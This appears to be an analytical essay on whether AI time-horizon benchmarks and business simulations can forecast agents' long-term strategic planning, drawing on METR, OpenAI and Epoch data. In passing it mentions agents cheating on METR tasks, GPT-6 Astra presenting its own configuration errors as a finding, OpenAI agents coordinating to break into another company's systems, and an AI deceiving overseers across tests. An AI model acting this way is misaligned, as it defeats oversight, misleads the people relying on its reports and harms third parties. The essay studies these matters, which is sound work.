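The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Almost every AI score has risen since 2025, so most pairs of them have risen together, even when they depend on different abilities. A better test is whether models that are unusually strong on one measure are also unusually strong on the other. METR's horizon estimates are too imprecise for that test, and METR has none for several of the relevant models. Fable 5.2 gives some reason to doubt that the two strengths go together. Hong (2026) reports in *How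 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models top Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, but Fable 5.2 came 12th at running a vending machine.

Results on CEO-Bench look much more like a jump. Most models lost nearly all their money, Opus 4.8 made $1.4 million, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made over $10 million. Measuring performance in money exaggerates the differences between models, because profits can pay for more growth. Over 70 weeks, a company that grows 3% a week becomes almost 8 times as large, while one that grows 4% a week becomes almost 16 times as large. Bankruptcy widens the gap further, since a slightly worse decision in a bad month can wipe out everything a company has earned. A small improvement in judgement could therefore change the score a great deal.

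The two simulations also rank the same models differently. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have scores on both. Of these five, Opus 4.7 did best on Vending-Bench 2, with $10,937, but its best CEO-Bench run lost 93% of the company's money. Fable 5 did worst on Vending-Bench 2, with about $5,700, and best on CEO-Bench. Some of this may be luck, because there were so few CEO-Bench runs. The tests also reward different things, since a vending business can grow steadily from week to week, while NovaMind has to lose money for months before it can make any. An agent that is good at the first may be poor at the second, and a single time horizon can't be a good guide to both.

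## Do the measured horizons carry over to open-ended work?

At a 50% success rate, agents' time horizons are roughly 18 times shorter on the everyday work of AI companies than on METR's test tasks. At 80%, they are 30 or more times shorter. Some of that difference, and possibly most of it, arises because the companies and METR count different people's hours. It is less clear whether agents are also improving more slowly on open-ended work, where nobody has defined a good result in advance.

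### METR's tests of judgment

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and METR researchers scored the designs. Evaluations are easy to design badly. For example, a model could write a simulation to test how well an agent manages a budget, and it could run without errors but be useless because an agent can get the top score by spending nothing. The designer has to anticipate such flaws, and no program can check for them.

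Newsroom America reports that METR employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year ago, models were "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true if the bar is a minimum standard, lower than what METR would need in order to use a design. Models could then have made progress despite producing no useful designs, but their higher rating would be poor evidence that they can do the job.

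In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Nobody can test an argument by running it, so a reader has to judge whether the conclusion follows and which objections matter. A strategist needs much the same skill to compare plans before any results come in.

METR had noticed similar weaknesses in June, when it found that Claude Mythos 5 did well on hard software tasks but, on a more open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's (2026) September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 included a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report.

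Tasks that take people the same time can differ in cost as well as in the judgment they require. Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents do somewhat worse on the costlier ones, although the doubling time is similar for costlier and cheaper tasks. So agents can be worse at a kind of work without improving more slowly at it.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers give to agents as part of their work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the agents' completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

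These rates count only tasks that an agent finished without help. METR's agents get no help either, but METR writes its tasks for newcomers and tries to include everything they need. A busy researcher may leave out something that any colleague would know. If the agent then needs a correction, the task doesn't count as a success, even if the correction took only a minute.

Udinmwen (2026), writing for the technology site TechRadar, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model once it has been trained). Agents usually failed at the inference tasks even though engineers can check inference code by running and timing it, so the results do not fit a simple division between verifiable work that agents do well and open-ended work that they do badly.

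The evidence on research judgment is anecdotal. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

In September, OpenAI announced in its earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were failing at about two-thirds of delegated tasks that take four to eight hours. The announcement can still be accurate, because being able to do a task doesn't imply any particular success rate and many delegated tasks are not well defined.

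OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, which makes the rise in success hard to interpret. Suppose researchers delegated only the two types of work above, and agents never got better at either. If checks on training runs rose from 0% to 39% of tasks, overall success would still rise from 25% to 46%. The mix could plausibly have changed a lot, because agents' running time grew elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

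The success rate could also be biased the other way, understating the improvement, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder problems. OpenAI's September report describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks. Grouping tasks by human time doesn't remove either bias, since one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

### Turning the success rates into horizons

METR's logistic formula gives a rough time horizon for this work if we assign each group of tasks a single length, the geometric mean of its limits. Those lengths are 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one, exactly one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 at the shorter length and −0.62 at the longer, a fall of 0.46 per doubling. If the same slope holds for shorter tasks, the success rate reaches 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes.

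| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because success rates improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length.

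The 80% figures are much less reliable. They are for tasks of about 15 minutes, extrapolated from tasks that take at least two hours. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would have been only six minutes longer, but the 80% horizon would have risen by half, to 24 minutes.

On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, 18 times the October figure of 2 hours 13 minutes for OpenAI's delegated work. The last model in METR's record with a horizon near the October figure was GPT-5, released 14 months earlier.

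### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports results for six leading models in five categories of work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. In a later round that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard.

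A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment or picking up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information in it that it was hard to read.

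One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is more relevant to strategy. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person might also set the limit too low, but losing a fifth of the answers should have prompted a check. In a long project, such a mistake could be damaging, since the agent would plan its next experiments around a false finding.

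Epoch's test is better evidence of what models can't yet do than of how fast they are improving. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, then however quickly models improve, they will keep failing the tasks that remain.

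### Are the benchmark horizons tens of times too long?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, is the most direct attack on extrapolating METR's trend to real work. Naam compares 80% horizons on real work with 80% horizons on benchmarks. He takes the real-work horizons from OpenAI's November data and from figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the benchmark horizons, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the METR horizon expected of a model with that score.

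The converted horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Against AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

The ratio of 33 is consistent with figures that do not depend on the index. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes (26.7 hours divided by 133), close to the 16 minutes in the table above. On benchmarks, 80% horizons have usually been between a sixth and a quarter of 50% horizons. That would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at 7 to 10 hours, roughly 25 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure.

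The ratio of 133 is less convincing. It relies on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, about three times what METR's own November result implies. It also compares the strongest models on the index with whatever models OpenAI's researchers were using, while the ratio of 33 is based on matched models.

Naam's essay has an addendum on three objections: that the index may be the wrong measure, that some real tasks are impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies.

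Converting an index score into a horizon assumes that the two will keep rising together. The 26.7-hour estimate suggests that this assumption is already failing for the strongest models. But this objection barely affects the ratio of 33, which can be reproduced without the index. METR's horizons also contain errors, but the ratio is still 14 after dividing by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for mistakes in the human times.

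Researchers may give an agent impossible tasks, such as fixing a program on a machine it can't reach or making an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80%. Excluding those tasks from the October calculation would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, still leaving a roughly tenfold gap. Excluding all of them is also debatable, because a good employee recognizes an impossible task and tells the manager, and knowing when to give up is part of strategic planning.

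**Differences between companies.** Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's work on AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. That is a looser standard than OpenAI's, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

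Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason to think Anthropic gets far more out of its agents than Naam's figures suggest. She starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress there has doubled. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, and even more so because the easier ideas have already been found. Cotra settles on about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

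A tenfold research speed-up is hard to reconcile with agents that reliably manage only 12-minute tasks. But uncertainty compounds with each step in Cotra's estimate, and staff can misjudge their own speed. A large speed-up also doesn't require agents that do open-ended work alone. Researchers might get much of it by choosing the direction themselves, delegating many well-defined tasks and checking each result. Anthropic's released models are not far ahead, since Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's tasks, so a large lead would have to come from unreleased models or from better ways of using them.

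A fourth objection may account for more of the gap than any of these three. METR measures how long a task takes a newcomer, while OpenAI probably measures how long it takes its own researchers, who know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as people who knew it. At those ratios, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 2 hours 13 minutes would take a newcomer between 11 and 40 hours. The top of that range equals GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks, so the entire gap at 50% could come from measuring different people. But those ratios come from only a few repairs, and the ratio at OpenAI could be much smaller.

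Naam's shorter horizons are still more useful than METR's to an employer who wants to know how much of an experienced researcher's work an agent can replace. But they don't show that METR's horizons are wrong, or that agents fail at real work because it is open-ended.

### The same curve at a lower level, or a slower curve?

If the horizon on open-ended work is shorter than on METR's tasks but doubles as fast, open-ended work lags by a constant delay. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-fold gap is a delay of about 15 months. If the horizon on open-ended work doubles more slowly, the delay keeps growing. For example, if the horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks doubled every seven months while METR's doubled every 3.6, the ratio between them would triple each year.

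Starting from 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in about September 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in the middle of 2032 if it doubled every seven months.

In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Measured in hours, the gap would grow whether open-ended work is on a slower curve or on the same curve with a delay. For example, horizons of 40 hours and 2.2 hours are about 38 hours apart. After both double, they are about 76 hours apart, although the delay is the same. Only a growing ratio between the horizons would show that open-ended work is on a slower curve.

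OpenAI's 50% horizon fits the same curve fairly well. The calculation above gives a doubling time of five months, slightly outside METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, but the result is sensitive to the slope of the curve. With a slope of 0.6 in both months, as for the example agent earlier, the rise in success on either group of tasks implies a doubling every 3.3 to 4 months, a range that includes METR's central estimate. METR's similar doubling times for costlier and cheaper tasks also suggest that the trend carries over to open-ended work, though a costly task is not necessarily open-ended. Models' rise from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations shows that their judgment is improving too, but those grades can't be converted into a doubling time.

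The slower curve also has some support. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the results. In an April analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three measures of coding, mathematics and general capability sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But a program can score WeirdML too, so the lack of acceleration there would be due to what companies train for rather than whether the work can be checked. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning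 models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

OpenAI's 50% and 80% horizons could both be right, even though they support different conclusions. Suppose agents improve quickly at three-quarters of the tasks that researchers delegate and always fail the rest. The 50% horizon would keep growing, because agents could reach 50% overall by succeeding at two-thirds of the tasks they are improving at. But they could never succeed more than 75% of the time, so they would have no 80% horizon. If the tasks they always fail are the ones that need judgment about what to attempt, a rapidly growing 50% horizon would be misleading evidence about strategic planning.

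To separate the two curves, the same people would have to grade several generations of models on a fixed set of open-ended tasks, without knowing which model produced which answer. OpenAI's data can't be used for this because the tasks change, and Epoch's set changes whenever Epoch retires a task. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer, and Kapoor has welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations of this kind. But Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

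For now, the figures slightly favour the view that horizons on delegated research tasks of a few hours follow the same curve at a lower level, because the 50% horizons are less fragile than the others. The measured horizons are too short and too mixed to support that conclusion about judgment in general, let alone about months-long plans.

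## Could strategic planning arrive suddenly while time horizons grow steadily?

Agents could go from almost always failing at strategic projects to usually succeeding within about a year, even if time horizons kept doubling at a constant rate. This could happen if a strategy succeeds only when many separate skills all work, because small gains in each skill multiply. There is much less evidence that strategic planning could arrive in a single jump from one model to the next, although researchers have found such jumps in simple abilities of small models.

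### Why a weaker version should come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a well-known case for gradual arrival in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. A worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds it first. If that version has nearly as large an effect, the world changes in stages. Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

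Christiano's essay is about AI's effect on the economy, not about strategy. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. World output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, which would take growth of about 19% a year, so the prediction is still untested.

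Gradual change in this sense can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

So far, weak AI strategists have come before good ones. Models that got stuck in loops while running a simulated vending machine preceded models that run one competently. But a weak strategist may have much less effect than a good one. An employer can test a programmer's code and keep what works, so a programmer whose code works half the time is still useful, unlike a chief executive who bankrupts half the companies she runs. Weak AI strategists may therefore appear in research papers long before anyone puts them to work, and few people outside the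 field would notice them.

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) replaces the question of whether a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale based on time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The scale has no separate threshold for planning ability.

| Time t | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
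| 1 second | Recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Diagnosing patients, writing short articles |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising large projects |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

If AI systems move up this scale one step at a time, agents that can negotiate well for a day will appear before agents that can run a company. But the scale does not show how fast systems will move up it, or whether they will skip steps. METR has measured that speed only for software tasks, so a 40-hour horizon on those tasks does not make GPT-6 Astra a one-week AGI.

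Ngo expected long plans to be a bottleneck. He wrote that staying coherent over time is very hard even for people, and that the longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans across many fields, while the best humans would still be better at pursuing a plan over several days. On this view, an agent's ability to write good plans is not evidence that it can carry them out.

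In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt compares METR's time horizons to the Keeling curve, the long record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. His point is that time horizons could give governments something to act on, as the Keeling curve did, since agents that can finish week-long tasks unsupervised pose different problems from agents limited to minutes. He does not claim that strategic planning will arrive gradually. He also notes that it is less obvious what to measure for AI than for climate, where scientists understood how emissions cause warming. Nguyen and Fithian add that the Keeling curve plots a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. Even a perfect record of carbon dioxide would not show that its effects arrive steadily, because an ice sheet can last through decades of warming and then collapse.

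### When a project needs many skills at once

Suppose an AI agent needs ten skills to make a new company profitable, including forecasting, bargaining and recognising when a plan has failed. The company fails if the agent gets any one of them wrong, and its success at each is independent of the others. If the agent gets each skill right half the time, the company succeeds 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). At 80% for each skill, the company succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time.

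If each skill improves as quickly as success on METR's tasks, its log-odds of success rise by 0.6 (the slope β used earlier) with every doubling of the horizon, or every 3.6 months at METR's estimated rate. An agent's success rate on the ten-skill project would then rise from 1% to 50% in about 13 months, compared with 28 months for a single skill. With a hundred skills instead of ten, the rise would take only about a month less. Thirteen months is about five model releases at Anthropic's pace in early 2026, so the rise would be fast but would not happen in a single jump.

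The rise would be slower if the skills tended to succeed or fail together, which is likely if they all depend partly on general ability. It could be faster if the skills were uneven. An agent with nine skills at 99% and a tenth at 5% succeeds less than 5% of the time. If the tenth then rises to 90%, the agent succeeds 82% of the time. METR's tasks might test the nine strong skills but not the weak one, such as interpreting sales figures that arrive months late. Time horizons would then not help predict when the weak skill would improve.

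The chances of completing each step of a long project multiply in the same way under Ord's rule of a constant failure rate, which *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* also uses. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the chance of failing a step roughly halves in that time. The table shows how the chance of completing a 1,000-hour project would change if horizons grew steadily from November 2026, under both this rule and METR's logistic curve.

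| Months from November 2026 | 50% time horizon | Success, constant failure rate | Success, logistic (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 0.000003% | 6% |
| 4 | 80 hours | 0.02% | 10% |
| 7 | 160 hours | 1.3% | 17% |
| 11 | 320 hours | 11% | 27% |
| 14 | 640 hours | 34% | 40% |
| 18 | 1,280 hours | 58% | 55% |

On the logistic curve, some agents already finish such projects, and their success rate climbs steadily. With a constant failure rate, agents appear incapable of the work for about seven months, then succeed more than half the time within another eleven months. The horizons are identical in both columns, so even if horizons grow smoothly, success at long projects could appear to rise either gradually or suddenly.

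The business simulations give mixed evidence about how many skills strategy requires. CEO-Bench scores look more like a jump than vending-machine balances do. But a simple fixed rule beat every model on CEO-Bench, so success there did not require ten skills.

### Are the jumps only in the scoring?

Researchers have argued over a similar question about language models since the early 2020s. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring.

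Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right improves from 50% to 80% to 95% as the model grows. If only a perfect answer counts, its score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong digits falls much more evenly, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. If a model gets each of L digits right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p^L, which is the calculation in the ten-skills example.

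Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models in the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when only exact answers counted, but they improved smoothly when the researchers measured how far each answer was from the right one. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the small models did better than chance on exact answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores that give no partial credit.

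This shows that smooth progress can look sudden, but not that all sudden progress is an illusion. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have real emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, criticizes the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. The measure divides the total improvement by the typical improvement from one model to the next. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although the last step is clearly a jump.

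Strategies often succeed or fail as a whole, so a jump in the outcome matters even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. A company that gets nine decisions right and runs out of cash on the tenth still goes bankrupt. An AI with a hidden plan gets caught if it deceives its overseers in nine tests and slips up in the tenth, but it may escape detection if it passes all ten. Changing the metric used to measure progress does not remove this danger.

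Smooth growth in the underlying skills makes the danger easier to predict if someone measures those skills. An evaluator who knew that a project needed ten skills, and that an agent had reached 80% on each, could calculate that a modest further improvement would raise the agent's chance of completing the project from 11% to 60%. An evaluator who saw only final results might miss this. For example, CEO-Bench ran each model three times, and an agent with an 11% chance of success has about a 71% chance of failing all three runs.

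### Can a single skill appear abruptly?

Later experiments found sudden changes that better scoring does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and compared their test results with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve sets of questions, performance improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

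The same threshold appeared on exam questions when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which allows partial credit. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance. In their results, performance starts to improve suddenly and then rises gradually. If strategic skills behave this way, a long record of complete failure is poor evidence that success is far off, though models should still go through a period of weak performance once improvement begins.

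Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that luck in training can also produce jumps. They trained hundreds of small models, each from a different random starting point, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that did well rose gradually. But anyone who trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump, because a model from the bad group might be followed by a larger one from the good group. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

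They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting part of it and retraining it 80 times. The difference was mostly whether the model had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is far from strategy. Still, the result could matter for the largest models because training them is so expensive that companies rarely repeat a run. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing some important skill. A company that trains one model will probably not see it, but if five companies each train one, there is a 41% chance that at least one model has it.

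*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence of what happens inside a model when an ability appears. It examined small models saved at many points during training. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. For most of the 143,000-step training run, these versions were 1,000 steps apart. The rise came earlier on average in larger models, but its timing varied with the random starting point.

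The leap coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on. Copying those patterns from the version after the leap into the version before it recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version already had nearly everything the improvement required, much like the agent with nine strong skills and one weak one.

These models have at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks involve predicting a single next word or number. Long-term strategy probably depends on many such abilities. If they appear at different times, their average can rise smoothly even though each one is abrupt. METR's measurements can also rise smoothly despite abrupt gains. Its earlier suite had 79 families of tasks, so if families counted equally, going from always failing to always succeeding on one of them would raise an agent's overall success rate by only about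 1.3 percentage points. A smoothly growing horizon is therefore compatible with a sudden gain in one important skill, though the experiments so far don't show that strategy depends on such a gain.

### Could time horizons themselves speed up?

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast, which underlies its AI 2027 scenario, includes the possibility that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. According to the group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, one of the forecast's methods extends METR's trend to predict when an AI will be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

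The argument for a speed-up is that people have no fixed limit on the length of tasks they can do. Someone who can do hour-long programming tasks still has a lot to learn before she can manage a month-long software project, such as how to organise code and recover from a bad design, but someone who can run a company for two years needs few new skills to run it for four. If each doubling of the horizon requires fewer new skills than the one before, an AI that had learned enough of them could handle tasks of any length. Similarly, Ngo's scale ends at one year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that do not require knowledge of the whole.

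In the forecast's simple version of this idea, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, all the doublings after November 2026 together take 3.6/(1 − 0.9), or 36 months. The time horizon would therefore be infinite by November 2029, compared with about 20 working years under steady doubling.

For much of that period, the two paths would be hard to tell apart. After a year, the horizon would be about 400 hours with steady growth and 580 with accelerating growth. That difference is smaller than the factor of two that METR's choice of tasks can introduce. With accelerating growth, the horizon would reach a working year after 16 months instead of 20.

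The simple version oddly implies that an agent that could handle only 40-second tasks would reach infinite horizons on the same day as one with a 40-hour horizon, because the date depends on the current doubling time but not on the current horizon. The blogger titotal examined this part of the forecast at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, and the AI Futures Project said that some of the points raised were useful in developing the forecast's replacement.

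METR's data provide little support for the speed-up. The original forecast gave equal weight to exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argued against giving much weight to a faster-than-exponential curve as a fit to the measured horizons. A reply from the forecasters' side mostly agreed about the historical data and said that the reasons for expecting acceleration were mainly conceptual.

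Newer figures don't settle the matter. The doubling time fell from about 4.5 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 3.6 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to what the 10% rule predicts. But if GPT-5's true horizon was just 15% longer than METR estimated, the two doubling times were the same.

The conceptual argument also depends on how time horizons are defined. Most startups fail, so an AI as good as an average founder would fail at most of them too, and its 50% horizon for founding companies would not be infinite. The argument makes more sense on a scale like Ngo's, which compares AI with people who have the same amount of time, than on METR's, which requires a fixed success rate.

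Later doublings might also need fewer skills, though those skills would be harder to learn. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that an AI in a data centre cannot practise founding a company or leading a political campaign a billion times a day. People have practised on tasks of many lengths by the time they grow up. Ngo similarly points out that training on long tasks takes more computing and more real time, which limits how much data developers can gather.

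### Could strategy come from training on other tasks?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities may generalize abruptly. Evolution shaped human minds for problems such as finding food and getting along with one another, but those minds can also build rockets. Similarly, an AI might become good enough at general problem-solving that it could suddenly handle many tasks outside its training, including long-term strategy. Soares's larger worry was that whatever kept the AI's aims acceptable during training would not extend as far as its abilities.

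Christiano had answered an earlier version of this comparison, based on the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so we shouldn't expect it to have produced chimpanzees half as good at science as people. AI companies, however, are trying to build useful systems and will build half-good ones along the way. This answer is persuasive for programming, which companies train directly, but less so for strategies that take years, because agents can hardly practise them. If strategic ability comes mainly as a by-product of training on shorter tasks, the comparison with evolution fits better than Christiano allowed.

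Progress so far has been uneven, as Claude Fable 5.2's 12th place in the vending-machine test showed, and there is little sign of a general leap. This is only weak evidence against Soares's prediction, since he expected the change to come at a higher level of ability than AI had reached. A clearer sign of a sudden leap would be a model with no special business training that suddenly did far better than its predecessors at several unrelated kinds of strategic work.

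### Teams of agents

A group of agents can sometimes finish a project far beyond any single agent's time horizon. Suppose a 1,000-hour project splits into 25 parts of 40 hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each. An agent working alone completes all 25 about 3 times in 100 million. If ten agents try each part independently, and a reliable test picks out any attempt that worked, the team completes the project 98% of the time.

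This calculation is far too favourable, because an agent fails some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did with about a third of those near its time horizon. If each of the project's 25 parts has a one-in-three chance of being impossible for the agent, the chance that none of them is impossible is only about 1 in 25,000. Teams whose agents use different models or methods would do better, but by an unknown amount.

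Teams also gain less when nobody can check the parts of their work. Ten agents can propose ten pricing strategies for a new product, but no quick test will identify the best one. The large software and mathematics projects of 2026 had compilers and proof checkers to check the parts. For strategy, a team may help more by dividing up the work, with some agents tracking rivals or watching the budget while others look for flaws in the plan. No single agent would then need all ten skills, although the agents would have to coordinate.

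In Ngo's scheme, a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year. METR's time horizons have no equivalent of n. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into another company's systems. Tests of single agents do not measure this kind of behavior.

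Larger teams of AI agents could suddenly increase the ability to sustain long projects without a sudden improvement in the underlying models. Anthropic used dozens of agents in its first formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and 1,000 in its second. A company with enough spare computing power and a scaffold that can coordinate the agents could make a similar change in a day, using a model whose time horizon METR had already published.

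## Would the measurements show strategic planning in time?

Time horizons alone would probably not warn outsiders in time that agents had become good strategists. METR has few tasks hard enough to test the best agents, agents sometimes cheat on them, and companies use new models internally before anyone publishes a measurement. But since early 2026, outside evaluators have had much better access to the companies' strongest models, and that access led to the most relevant public finding about strategy.

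### Running out of hard tasks

Measuring an agent's 50% horizon precisely requires many tasks shorter than the horizon, which the agent usually completes, and many longer ones, which it usually fails. By early 2026, there were few tasks that the best agents usually failed. METR's suite included tasks of up to about 30 hours, but only 19 were estimated to take more than eight hours, too few for reliable measurements above 16 hours.

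In an interview for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours (METR's corrected figure is about 12). He said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20. Twenty hours is 1.3 doublings of 8, so one task could change the estimate as much as nearly five months of growth at METR's November rate.

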